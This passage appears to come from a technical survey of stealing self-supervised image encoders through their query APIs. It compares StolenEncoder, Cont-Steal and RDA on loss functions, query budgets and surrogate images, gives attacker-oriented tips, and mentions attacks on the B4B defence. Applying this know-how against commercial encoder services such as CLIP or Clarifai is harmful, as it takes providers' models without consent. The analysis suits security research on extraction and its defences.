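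The traffic-sign result is much worse than the one Liu and colleagues reported. In the rerun, classifiers built on the target encoder were 61.76% accurate, and those built on the copy reached 63.70% of that, or about 39%. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues used a single linear layer as the downstream classifier, whereas Liu and colleagues used two hidden layers, which can make up for some distortions in the copy's vectors that a linear layer can't. The copy's network, a ResNet-18, was also smaller. Neither group tested how much each difference matters.

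The rerun supports using a limited number of queries on new images rather than on several versions of the same ones. Wu and colleagues' own attack averages the target's vectors over several versions of each image. With 2,500 queries, its copy reached 65.38% accuracy on CIFAR10 using 500 images in five versions each, and 76.36% using 2,500 images in one version each. Ten times as many queries raised StolenEncoder's accuracy only modestly, from 71.98% with 2,500 images to 76.23% with 25,000.

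### The distance measure and the weight

Liu and colleagues found that, for the encoder trained on CIFAR10, stolen accuracy was 79.43% with Euclidean distance but only 61.07% with cosine distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), whose Euclidean distance is 5. A copy trained on cosine distance can therefore get the length of every vector wrong without penalty, and the downstream classifier may need those lengths.

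However, Wu and colleagues got the opposite ranking in their attack. Averaged over seven tasks, stolen accuracy was 61.00% with squared Euclidean distance and 72.54% with cosine similarity. Their set-up differs in at least two ways that could matter. First, they square the distance, so the images that the copy matches worst have the most influence on each adjustment. With plain Euclidean distance, every image counts about equally. Second, they train the copy to match an average of several vectors. When those vectors point in different directions, the average is shorter than their typical length, so its length reflects the target's behaviour less accurately. Neither group isolated the cause, so an attacker would do better to try both measures than to rely on either result.

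Liu and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, the weight of $L_2$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only $L_1$, the version that scored 51.50% on traffic signs. Above zero, there is little reason to expect a sharp optimum, because the two losses seldom conflict. A copy that returns the stored vector for an image and for all its altered versions satisfies both. They conflict mainly when an altered version of one image closely resembles another image in the dataset, or when the copy is too small to match all the stored vectors.

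### Which images the attacker sends

The substitution helps most when the attacker doesn't have the provider's training data. Sha and colleagues reran StolenEncoder against an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and tested the copies on the CIFAR10 task. When the surrogate images also came from CIFAR10, agreement with the target was 0.785 for plain matching of the original images and 0.811 for StolenEncoder. When they came from STL10, agreement fell to 0.499 for plain matching but only to 0.766 for StolenEncoder.

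A plausible explanation is that CIFAR10 images already cover the inputs on which Sha and colleagues tested the copy, so its errors on other images barely affect the results. With STL10, the copy has to generalise to somewhat different images, and augmentation helps. Liu and colleagues also tested surrogate images from inside and outside the training distribution, and the rerun supports their choice of outside images as the default.

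An attacker who wants to classify traffic signs can get better results by querying the encoder with other kinds of images. Wu and colleagues used their own attack to copy the CIFAR10 encoder with 2,500 images from each of several collections. On the traffic-sign task, Tiny ImageNet images gave the highest stolen accuracy, at 62.75%, followed by CIFAR10 (59.34%), the traffic signs themselves (54.84%) and house numbers (42.00%). On the CIFAR10 task, CIFAR10 images were best at 81.33%, with Tiny ImageNet close behind at 79.39%.

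Wu and colleagues suggest that varied photographs reveal more of what the encoder can represent. Traffic signs differ in only a few ways, so their vectors probably cover a small part of the space and leave the copy's behaviour elsewhere largely undetermined. Varied photographs are also easy for an attacker to find, and using them requires no knowledge of the provider's data or the eventual task.

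### The copy's network

The attacker can choose any network for the copy, but Liu and colleagues found that one that is too small performs worse. An encoder is harder to compress than a classifier. A small classifier has to reproduce only a few class scores and can ignore everything else, whereas a copied encoder has to reproduce hundreds of numbers, and its training doesn't show which ones a future task will need.

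A copy that can't match everything will tend to match the directions in which the target's vectors vary most, because that reduces the loss most. Suppose an encoder returns two unrelated numbers with a mean of zero, one with a typical size of 10 and the other with a typical size of 1. A copy that gets the first right and always returns zero for the second misses only about 1% of the total squared variation, but it is useless for any task that depends on the second number. This may be one reason weak copies do much worse on traffic signs than on handwritten digits.

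The size of the copy's network only partly explains its accuracy. Sha and colleagues used Cont-Steal, their contrastive attack, to copy ResNet-18 encoders with five architectures. When the target was trained with SimCLR, the copy's accuracy was 0.839 with a ResNet-18, 0.840 with a ResNet-50 and 0.811 with MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. DenseNet161, which is much larger than ResNet-18, reached only 0.828. Sha and colleagues suspect that MobileNetV2 and DenseNet161 did slightly worse because their designs differ more from the target's. When the target was trained with BYOL, another self-supervised method, MobileNetV2 did marginally better than ResNet-18.

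Some of a small copy's deficit may also come from stopping training too early. In a study of ordinary knowledge distillation, *Knowledge distillation* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) trained a ResNet-50 student to imitate a teacher classifier that needs about ten times as much computing to run. On four small and medium-sized datasets, the student was well short of the teacher's accuracy after 100 epochs but matched it after far more epochs than usual. It isn't clear how far this result applies to encoders, where the student has much more to reproduce.

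### How the provider trained the target

Liu and colleagues attacked encoders trained with SimCLR and with MoCo. Both are contrastive methods, but MoCo compares each image with a stored queue of vectors that a second, slowly changing encoder produced from earlier batches. Each method trains the encoder to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image, so the reasoning behind $L_2$ applies to both.

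Sha and colleagues' results for plain matching suggest that neither method gives much protection. With STL10 as the surrogate dataset, agreement was 0.479 for a MoCo encoder and 0.499 for a SimCLR encoder.

StolenEncoder may work less well on encoders trained in other ways. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, so its training doesn't directly reward it for ignoring a change of colour. Sha and colleagues found MAE harder to steal than CLIP using plain matching, which reached an agreement of 0.555 for MAE and 0.815 for CLIP with CIFAR10 as the surrogate dataset. Plain matching uses no altered images, so sensitivity to augmentation can't explain that gap. They did not run StolenEncoder on either model.

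### Does the target really ignore the alterations?

*Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) gives some support for the assumption behind $L_2$. It uses CKA, the similarity score from the previous section, to test seven encoders trained on ImageNet. The self-supervised encoders were largely insensitive to the colour shifts and blurring used in their training, although two clustering-based methods were more sensitive.

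Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Substance or Style* (2023). They applied 30 transformations to ImageNet pictures and trained a small network to identify the transformation, if any, from the vector alone. Its accuracy was 93.05% with SimCLR's vectors, 96.45% with CLIP's and 97.67% with MAE's, compared with about 3% for guessing. SimCLR was fairly insensitive to hue, saturation and brightness, but blurring left a clear trace even though SimCLR trains on blurred images.

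The two findings are compatible, because CKA can miss a change that a classifier detects. Suppose blurring adds the same small vector to the encoder's output for every image. CKA subtracts the average from each set of vectors before comparing them, so the score is still exactly 1. A classifier can still learn to recognise the shift, and the Euclidean distance in $\delta$ includes all of it. However, a tiny but consistent shift is enough for detection, so a high detection rate doesn't mean that $\delta$ is large. The relevant quantity for StolenEncoder is the size of the shift relative to the distances between the encoder's outputs for different images, which neither study measures.

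*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) approaches the same problem by generating new images from an encoder's vectors. Vectors from SimCLR and DINO, another self-supervised encoder, still contained information about an object's scale, the background colours and whether the picture was grey.

Some alterations do move the vectors enough to change a classifier's predictions. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) applied a linear classifier to DINO's vectors for STL10. It correctly classified only 71% of arbitrarily rotated images and 58% of noisy ones. An attacker can leave out rotations and noise, since the attacker chooses $A$.

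The same paper also suggests why a violated assumption need not ruin the copy. Eikenberry and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a small network after it to remove the effect of the alterations, which raised accuracy to 94% on rotated images and 86% on noisy ones. StolenEncoder likewise trains the copy to keep its output the same under alterations that change the target's output. This is an improvement for many tasks, but it would hurt where the altered property matters, as colour does for telling birds apart.

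By default, StolenEncoder's surrogate images come from outside the encoder's training data, so $\delta$ should be larger for them than for the training images. *EncoderMI* (Hongbin Liu, Jinyuan Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that an encoder tends to give more similar vectors to altered versions of an image from its training data than to altered versions of other images. The difference was large enough to tell whether an image had been in the training data with 88.7% to 96.5% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

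Wu and colleagues object to the assumption on these grounds. They made 500 altered versions of each of five images and plotted the vectors that a CIFAR10 encoder returned. Some versions landed far from the rest of their group or among the vectors of another image. For those versions, the original image's vector is a poor substitute for the vector the encoder returned. In a second test, with 50 versions of one image, the average of the versions' vectors was more similar to the individual vectors than the original's vector was. This is weaker evidence, because an average is almost bound to be closer to the vectors it was calculated from.

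These problems might also show up only in longer training. Beyer and colleagues tested much the same shortcut in distillation, computing the teacher's output once per image and showing the student altered versions. On 1,020 flower photographs, students trained this way for 10,000 epochs had a lower training loss than those that saw the same views as the teacher, but they did worse on new images. On ImageNet, students trained with the shortcut began to overfit after 600 epochs. Beyer and colleagues also warn that choices that look poor in a run of normal length are often the best in a long one.

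Liu and colleagues' comparison of $L_2$ with $L_2'$ ran for 100 epochs, too few to reveal such an effect. Querying the target encoder for its real answers in every epoch might help in a much longer run, but 10,000 epochs on 2,500 images would take about 25 million queries. Extra training without extra queries seems to achieve little. When Wu and colleagues extended StolenEncoder to 300 epochs, its accuracy levelled off below that of their own attack.

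## Do contrastive losses or averaged answers make better copies?

Both can help, but how much depends on the downstream task and on how many queries the attacker can make. StolenEncoder trains the copy by pulling its vector for each image towards the stored answer for that image. Cont-Steal, the attack of Sha and colleagues, uses a contrastive loss, which also pushes the vector away from the answers for other images. An attacker can also improve the answers by querying several altered versions of an image and averaging the returned vectors. RDA ("refine, discriminate and align"), the attack of Wu and colleagues, combines this averaging with a contrastive loss.

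### Direct extraction with different losses

Losses are easiest to compare in the attack that Dziedzic and colleagues call direct extraction. The attacker queries the target with an image, runs the same image through the copy, and adjusts the copy to reduce a loss between the two vectors. Augmentation is optional. In the main comparison, the target was an encoder trained on CIFAR10, and the attacker queried it with 9,000 images from CIFAR10's test set. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of linear classifiers on three downstream tasks.

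| Loss | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Target encoder) | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Mean squared error | 75.5 | 64.8 | 58.8 |
| InfoNCE | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Soft nearest neighbour | 76.9 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Wasserstein | 63.9 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| Supervised contrastive | 78.5 | 63.1 | 67.1 |
| Barlow Twins | 26.9 | 26.6 | 26.2 |

Mean squared error compares the copy's vector for an image with the target's vector for the same image. InfoNCE has the same form as SimCLR's loss, so the copy's vector has to be closer to the target's vector for that image than to the target's vectors for the rest of the batch. The soft nearest neighbour loss is also contrastive, but its original form compares Euclidean distances. On CIFAR10 and STL10, the three losses are within about two points of one another. On house numbers, which look least like the queries, the two contrastive losses beat mean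 squared error by 8.5 and 10.8 points.

The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must change to become another, did much worse. Barlow Twins did worst, probably because it can penalise an exact copy. It rewards a copy when each number in its vector matches the corresponding number in the target's and is uncorrelated with the target's other numbers, so an exact copy scores badly if the target's own numbers are correlated with one another.

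The 78.5% for the supervised contrastive loss may be inflated, so the other two columns are a fairer guide. This loss also pulls together images with the same label, and the labels came from CIFAR10's test set. That set has only 10,000 images, so unless the final evaluation left out the 9,000 queries, the copy was tested mostly on images whose labels it had trained on.

The best loss also depends on the number of queries. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that squared error tends to suit small budgets and InfoNCE large ones. In attacks on a larger encoder trained on ImageNet, going from 50,000 to 200,000 ImageNet queries raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 51.0% to 56.1% with squared error, and from 65.2% to 79.0% with InfoNCE. When the queries were 50,000 CIFAR10 images, squared error did better than InfoNCE on CIFAR10 (75.7% against 61.8%) but much worse on STL10 (27.3% against 56.8%).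 This suggests that squared error closely fits the kind of image used in the queries but generalises less well to other kinds.

### Rebuilding the projection head

Since SimCLR's loss acts on the output of the projection head, an attacker might hope to do better by rebuilding the discarded head and comparing its outputs. Dziedzic and colleagues queried the target with two altered versions of each image and trained a small network to map the two answers to similar outputs. They then trained the copy through this network.

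The result was 59.9% on CIFAR10, against 76.9% for direct extraction with the soft nearest neighbour loss. Comparing after the head didn't cause the low score, because an attacker with the provider's real head reached 75.6%. But having the real head made little difference. With the same loss, InfoNCE, an attacker without any head scored 75.5%, and the differences on STL10 and SVHN were also below half a point.

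Rebuilding improved copies trained with some losses, including InfoNCE, but worsened those trained with squared error. It also needs two queries per image and a good guess at how the provider trained the encoder, so direct extraction is the better choice.

### The Cont-Steal loss

Cont-Steal takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two random views of each. One view goes to the target, which returns $t_i$ for image $i$, and the other goes to the copy, which returns $s_i$. The loss for image $i$ is

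$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_k)/\tau) + \sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is the temperature, as in SimCLR. The vectors $s_i$ and $t_i$ form the positive pair, which training pulls together. There are two kinds of negative pairs, which training pushes apart. Some consist of the copy's vector for image $i$ and the target's vector for another image, and the others of the copy's vectors for two different images. At the batch size of 128 that Sha and colleagues use, each image has one positive pair and 254 negative ones.

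Here is one loss term for a batch of three images. Suppose the target returns $t_1 = (1, 0)$, $t_2 = (0, 1)$ and $t_3 = (-1, 0)$. The copy already matches the target on the second and third images, but it returns $s_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ for the first. With $\tau = 0.5$, the terms are:

| $s_1$ compared with | Similarity | $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ (positive) | 0.8 | 4.953 |
| $t_2$ | 0.6 | 3.320 |
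| $t_3$ | −0.8 | 0.202 |
| $s_2$ | 0.6 | 3.320 |
| $s_3$ | −0.8 | 0.202 |

The right-hand column adds up to 11.997, so the loss is $-\log(4.953/11.997) \approx 0.885$.

If the copy instead errs in the other direction and returns $(0.8, -0.6)$, its similarity to $t_1$ is still 0.8 and its Euclidean distance is still 0.63, so a loss computed on one image at a time is the same for both errors. The contrastive loss falls to 0.185 because the copy's output is now farther from the second image's vector.

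Sha and colleagues describe the other images as "anchors" that help to locate each vector. The right answer depends only on $t_1$, so the anchors add no information about it, but they change which errors the loss penalises heavily. This matters because a copy trained on a limited set of images won't match the target exactly on new ones, and errors that bring the vectors of different images closer together harm a downstream classifier most.

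In the same example, an exact match, $s_1 = (1, 0)$, has a loss of 0.268, higher than the 0.185 for $(0.8, -0.6)$. So this term rewards the copy for moving the first image further from the second than the target does. With many images in a batch, these effects partly cancel, but the loss still favours vectors that are spread more evenly than the target's. A loss that only rewards matching the target's vectors is therefore better for someone who needs the provider's actual vectors.

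Wu and colleagues had this problem with CLIP, whose vectors are less evenly spread than those of an encoder trained with SimCLR on ImageNet. They weighted the contrastive part of their loss a twentieth as heavily as the matching part. An attacker can make the same adjustment, because they can see from the target's answers how its vectors are spread.

### How much of the gain comes from contrast?

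Cont-Steal's headline result is for an attacker who has only STL10 images and wants to copy a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10. On the STL10 task, Cont-Steal's copy was 71.4% accurate, compared with 45.7% for a copy trained by plain matching. Plain matching used squared error on the original images, so the two methods differ in both the loss and the use of augmentation.

Another test by Sha and colleagues helps to separate the effects of augmentation and contrast. They again queried with STL10 images but used CIFAR10 as the downstream task. Plain matching reached an agreement of 0.499. StolenEncoder, which adds augmentation without contrast, reached 0.766. InfoNCE, which adds contrast, reached 0.806, without augmentation if the rerun followed Dziedzic and colleagues. Cont-Steal, which uses both, reached 0.829. Either addition alone therefore seems to give most of the gain, and combining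 them adds a little more.

It is less clear what each kind of negative pair contributes. In a test on an encoder trained with BYOL, removing one kind cut agreement from 0.817 to 0.314. The paper's text describes the removed pairs as two of the copy's own vectors, but its table labels them as pairs involving the target's vectors. The table is more likely to be right. Removing the copy's own pairs turns Cont-Steal's loss into InfoNCE, which reached 0.806 on the SimCLR encoder, so it shouldn't lower agreement so much.

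Sha and colleagues also argue that more negative pairs are better, as they are in contrastive pre-training. Their results for different batch sizes don't support this. Agreement was highest, at 0.827, with 16 images per batch (30 negative pairs for each image) and lowest, at 0.775, with 256 images (510 pairs). Smaller batches also mean more weight updates per epoch, which may have hidden a benefit from the extra pairs. Still, the attacker doesn't need the huge batches that SimCLR does.

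Cont-Steal's drawback is that it needs many queries. It sends the target a new view of each image in every epoch, so an attacker who trains for 100 epochs pays for 100 queries per image.

### Averaging the answers in advance

Wu and colleagues avoid this by collecting all the answers before training. RDA makes $n$ altered versions of image $x_i$, normally ten, queries the target with each, and stores the average:

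$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} f_t(A_c(x_i))$$

Here $A_c(x_i)$ is the $c$-th altered version of $x_i$. The average, which Wu and colleagues call a prototype, stays fixed throughout training, so extra epochs need no extra queries.

There is a good mathematical reason why this should lose little. Write $t_c$ for the target's answer to version $c$ and $s$ for the copy's vector. For squared error,

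$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \lVert s - t_c \rVert^2 = \lVert s - p \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \lVert t_c - p \rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the copy, so training on the average has exactly the same effect as training on all $n$ answers at once. For a contrastive loss, this is only roughly true.

The argument requires that the copy and the target see different views, as they do in Cont-Steal. The copy then cannot learn how the target's vector changes with a particular crop or tint, only the typical answer, which ten queries are enough to estimate fairly well. If the variation between views is random, the error in the average is about 32% of the variation in a single answer with ten views, and 10% with a hundred. With 2,500 surrogate images, Wu and colleagues saw no improvement beyond ten views.

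### The RDA loss

RDA's loss is the weighted sum $L = \lambda_1 L_D + \lambda_2 L_A$. The discriminating part, $L_D$, closely resembles Cont-Steal's loss, with the averages $p_i$ in place of the target's fresh answers. The copy processes five views of each image per epoch, which costs computing time but no queries. The aligning part is

$$L_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\log a_i - \log c_i\right)$$

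where $a_i$ is the mean squared distance between the copy's vectors for image $i$ and $p_i$, and $c_i$ is their mean cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first term therefore covers both length and angle, and the second covers angle alone.

The logarithms are meant to make the copy keep improving on images it already matches well. If $a_i$ rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the loss grows by 0.29, but a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. The effect is reversed for the similarity, where a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.12 and a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 adds 0.29. When Wu and colleagues removed the logarithms, accuracy dropped by 0.8 to 3.9 points on all four tasks they tried.

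Including both length and angle in the loss also helped. Adding only the squared distance to the contrastive part gave an average accuracy of 61.81% over four tasks, adding only the cosine term gave 63.03%, and adding both gave 65.03%.

However, the full loss is barely better than a much simpler one. Averaged over seven tasks, it scored 73.28%, while plain cosine similarity scored 72.54%. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

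| Loss | CIFAR10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Mean of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity alone | 80.23 | 75.94 | 55.53 | 72.54 |
| Contrastive part ($L_D$) alone | 75.54 | 71.15 | 65.77 | 72.23 |
| Full RDA loss | 79.39 | 73.74 | 62.75 | 73.28 |

The contrastive loss adds ten points on traffic signs but loses almost five on both CIFAR10 and house numbers. The combined loss is a compromise for an attacker who doesn't yet know the task. Wu and colleagues suggest that matching fits the copy more tightly to the surrogate images, which helps on tasks that resemble them and hurts on traffic signs. This explanation is plausible for CIFAR10, but house numbers don't look much like the varied photographs in Tiny ImageNet.

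### Why cosine similarity failed in one test and worked in others

Liu and colleagues found that StolenEncoder did much worse with cosine distance than with Euclidean distance, which they attributed to cosine ignoring vector length. That can't be the main problem, because the Cont-Steal loss uses only cosine similarities and still produces good copies. The thief trains a new classifier on the copy's vectors, and that classifier doesn't need the target's lengths as long as the copy's own lengths are reasonably consistent.

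A more likely explanation is that cosine distance changes very little when angles are small. A standard ResNet's features are never negative, so its feature vectors all point into the same corner of the space, and the angles between them can be small. Suppose the target returns (10, 0) for one image and (10, 2) for another, and a poor copy returns (10, 1) for both. The copy has lost the only difference between the two images, but its cosine similarity to each correct answer is 0.995 out of a maximum of 1.

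A contrastive loss on the same cosine similarities is far more sensitive to the error than cosine distance. It compares each vector with the other image's and divides the similarities by a small temperature, 0.07 in RDA. In this example, the Cont-Steal loss at that temperature is about 1.12 per image for the poor copy and 0.92 for an exact one. The gap of 0.20 is some 40 times the cosine distance of 0.005. Euclidean distance also detects the error, because each of the copy's vectors is off by 1.

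The result also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues compared the distances only on traffic signs. In tests by Wu and colleagues, plain cosine similarity trails the contrastive loss most on traffic signs, but it is ahead on five of the other six tasks. So cosine similarity is a reasonable basis for copying, and adding negative pairs helps mainly where the images differ in small ways. *BESA* also finds that cosine similarity works better than squared or absolute distance on a related problem, training a network to undo a provider's alterations to the vectors.

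This doesn't explain everything, because Wu and colleagues got only 32.79% on traffic signs with squared error, well below their result for cosine similarity. Their ranking of the two is still the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found with Euclidean distance. Different implementations of what is the same loss in name can also give very different results. With the KL divergence, which converts both vectors into probabilities and then compares them, Sha and colleagues got an agreement of about 0.2, but Wu and colleagues averaged 70.58%, better than with InfoNCE. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test every loss with the same target, surrogate images, network and classifier.

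### Comparing the attacks by queries

Wu and colleagues ran four attacks on the same CIFAR10-trained encoder, each with the same 2,500 surrogate images and 100 epochs of training. The last column gives stolen accuracy as a percentage of target accuracy, averaged over seven tasks.

| Attack | Queries per image | Total queries | Mean SA/TA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 1 | 2,500 | 64.0 |
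| StolenEncoder | 1 | 2,500 | 82.1 |
| Cont-Steal | 100 | 250,000 | 88.5 |
| RDA, original images | 1 | 2,500 | 89.8 |
| RDA, ten views averaged | 10 | 25,000 | 93.7 |

RDA beat Cont-Steal by 1.22 points with 1% of the queries and by 5.20 points with 10%. Averaging had no part in the first of these gains, because the attacker queried each original image once. The credit for it belongs to RDA's loss and its extra training views, which also put it 7.7 points ahead of StolenEncoder for the same number of queries. Averaging ten views then added another 4.0 points, at ten times the price. (Without averaging, RDA was still slightly behind Cont-Steal on traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST.)

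For a fixed number of queries, averaging looks like a poor choice, since RDA does better with more images than with more versions of each. With 2,500 queries, using even two versions each of 1,250 images, instead of 2,500 images once, lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by about five points. With 25,000 queries, RDA reached 78.50% from 2,500 images in ten versions, about two points more than StolenEncoder got from 25,000 different images. RDA would probably do better still with 25,000 different images, given the results with 2,500 queries, but that comparison is missing. Averaging makes most sense for an attacker who is short of images.

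Wu and colleagues left Cont-Steal out of the equal-budget test because 2,500 queries would cover only 25 images at 100 epochs. But an attacker could train for fewer epochs, and results from Sha and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Cont-Steal reached an agreement of 0.562 with a tenth of the surrogate images and ten epochs, while plain matching reached 0.479 with all the images and 100 epochs. Both attacks would need one query for every image in the full set, since plain matching can reuse its stored answers. Cont-Steal's advantage therefore doesn't depend on a larger query budget.

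### How fair are the comparisons?

In each of these comparisons, the winning attack's developers chose the test conditions. Sha and colleagues don't state how many queries each attack used. If StolenEncoder queried each image once, as it usually does, and Cont-Steal queried each image once per epoch, Cont-Steal had far more information to work with.

For its experiments, the RDA team wrote its own version of StolenEncoder from the paper because the attack's code had not been released, according to the project's code repository, published by ShuchiWu as *Refine, Discriminate and Align (RDA)*. The team also chose the best epoch of each copy by testing it on labelled CIFAR10 images, which come from the same collection as the target's training data. A real attacker might not know which collection to use.

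The experimental set-up matters most on the traffic-sign task. In tests by Wu and colleagues, StolenEncoder retained 63.70% of the target's accuracy on this task and Cont-Steal retained 95.55%. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the two methods' averages. But Liu and colleagues got 98% from StolenEncoder in their own tests, which leaves almost no room for a contrastive loss to do better. On the CIFAR10 task, where the two groups' StolenEncoder results show no such discrepancy, Cont-Steal led by only 1.4 points.

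Contrastive losses can help more on harder tasks. On Food101, a collection of food images in 101 classes, Wu and colleagues report that StolenEncoder retained 40.04% of the target's accuracy, Cont-Steal 79.29% and RDA 79.77%. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 44.58%, 54.88% and 57.37%. Cont-Steal and RDA, which use contrastive losses, clearly outperformed StolenEncoder on both datasets and differed little from each other.

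### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has concentrated on getting past defences. *BESA* (2025) tries to restore altered vectors before the copy is trained on them, and it works with plain matching, StolenEncoder or Cont-Steal without changes to them. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a provider protected by B4B, which degrades answers for users whose queries cover an unusually wide range, and reports that the copy performs almost as well as the original. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) aims only to find the size of the squares into which a vision-language model divides an image. An attacker can use that knowledge to craft images that mislead the model, but it doesn't yield a copy of the encoder.

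## How close do stolen encoders come to the original's accuracy?

On easy tasks, classifiers built on a stolen encoder are usually within a few points of those built on the original. On harder tasks, they can lose a fifth or more of the original's accuracy. Most published results are given as SA/TA, the stolen accuracy as a percentage of the target accuracy. A high ratio can overstate what an attacker gained by querying the provider, because an attacker who never queries it can also get fairly close to the original's accuracy.

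### StolenEncoder's results

Liu and colleagues first copied three small encoders that they had trained themselves on STL10, CIFAR10 and Food101. The surrogate images came from ImageNet and numbered a twentieth of the target's training set. Across four downstream tasks, the ratio of the copy's accuracy to the original's (SA/TA) was at least 98%. On traffic signs, the hardest task, accuracy fell from 80.67% to 79.43% for the CIFAR10 encoder and from 79.69% to 78.12% for the Food101 encoder. On house numbers, the copies were more accurate than the originals, with ratios of 125% to 129%.

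The next three targets were Google's ImageNet encoder, OpenAI's CLIP and Clarifai's paid service. This time the surrogate images came from STL10, with 64,058 used for the ImageNet encoder, 113,000 for CLIP and only 5,000 for Clarifai. The table gives the target encoder's accuracy followed by the stolen encoder's, in per cent.

| Downstream task | ImageNet encoder | CLIP | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
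| MNIST | 98.18 → 98.70 | 98.66 → 96.56 | 97.39 → 97.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.49 → 89.91 | 90.37 → 84.75 | 89.57 → 88.15 |
| SVHN | 72.73 → 78.56 | 70.87 → 71.27 | 67.21 → 68.42 |
| GTSRB | 75.29 → 76.96 | 80.46 → 74.50 | 61.00 → 58.16 |

The stolen encoders reach 93% to 108% of the originals' accuracy. The Clarifai result is the most realistic of the three because Liu and colleagues knew neither the architecture nor the training data of the encoder they copied.

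The stolen copy of CLIP lost the most accuracy, possibly because OpenAI used only random crops as augmentation when training the original. StolenEncoder assumes that the target gives nearly the same vector for a picture and a flipped or recoloured copy of it, and CLIP's training did less to encourage this similarity.

The ratio of the copy's accuracy to the target's also makes losses look small when the target is very accurate. On MNIST, the copy of CLIP kept 98% of the target's accuracy but made about 2.6 times as many mistakes, with an error rate of 3.44% instead of 1.34%. On Fashion-MNIST, the copy kept 94% of the target's accuracy but made 58% more mistakes.

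### Results on harder tasks

Wu and colleagues also attacked Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP, using RDA with 40,000 and 60,000 images from Tiny ImageNet. The copies were ResNet-18s, much smaller than the originals. Six of the eight ratios were between 94% and 99%. The other two were 81.39% and 82.81%, well below any that Liu and colleagues reported.

Dziedzic and colleagues found even larger drops in accuracy. They attacked a publicly available ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet and queried it with ImageNet training images, which should favour the attacker. The table gives the percentage accuracy of copies trained with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, on increasing numbers of queries.

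| Downstream task | Target | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 | Final SA/TA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 98 |
| STL10 | 94.9 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 90 |
| SVHN | 79.39 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 48.3 | 71.5 | 90 |
| CIFAR10 | 90.33 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 89 |
| CIFAR100 | 71.45 | 35.1 | 38.9 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 80 |

With 250,000 queries, the copy's accuracy was within two percentage points of the target's on Fashion-MNIST but more than 14 points lower on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. A copy made with 50,000 queries reached 96% of the target's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 49% on CIFAR100.

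The CIFAR100 figure was still rising at 250,000 queries, so it isn't an upper limit. Individual entries may also have large errors. Accuracy on house numbers fell by 13 points when queries increased from 100,000 to 200,000, then rose by 23 points with another 50,000, and it is hard to see why more data would cause these swings.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Liu and colleagues and Dziedzic and colleagues had only two tasks in common for an ImageNet encoder. Their ratios were 98.3% and 98.2% respectively on Fashion-MNIST, but 108% and 90% on house numbers. Dziedzic and colleagues found their largest loss on CIFAR100, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

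Wu and colleagues' rerun of StolenEncoder supports this explanation because only the downstream task varies. A single copy of a CIFAR10 encoder kept 98.76% of the target's accuracy on MNIST and 68.78% on CIFAR100. A CIFAR100 classifier has to tell maples from oaks, which probably depends on small differences between vectors. A copy can lose these differences and still let an MNIST classifier tell a 3 from an 8.

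Image size may matter for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues enlarged every picture to 224 by 224 pixels for the large encoders, but enlarging a picture adds no detail. Three of their four tasks use pictures that were originally no more than 32 pixels wide (MNIST digits are 28), so these tasks can't measure whether a copy has kept the target's ability to use fine detail. Wu and colleagues ran a few small tests with more complex photographs at 224 pixels. In these tests, StolenEncoder kept 79.81% of the target's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which supplied the surrogate images, but less than half on food and on bird species.

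The downstream classifier's contribution is less clear. Liu and colleagues used one with two hidden layers, while the other two groups used a weaker one, a single linear layer. When Liu and colleagues shrank the hidden layers from 512 and 256 neurons to 128 and 64, accuracy fell from 80.67% to 74.58% for the target and from 79.43% to 72.56% for the copy, so the ratio barely changed. Training the classifier for 100 epochs instead of 500 lowered the ratio only from 98% to 95%, although both accuracies dropped by more than 15 points. This is some evidence that the classifier isn't the main cause, but Liu and colleagues didn't try a linear one.

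The choice of loss clearly matters on hard tasks. With 200,000 queries, Dziedzic and colleagues got 53.4% accuracy on CIFAR100 with InfoNCE and 22.6% with squared error. On Fashion-MNIST, the two losses differed by less than three points. Their main attacks didn't use augmentation, which they suspect is why their copies got worse so quickly with fewer queries. StolenEncoder uses augmentation, so it might do better on CIFAR100 against the same ImageNet encoder, but none of the three groups tested this.

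### Ratios above 100%

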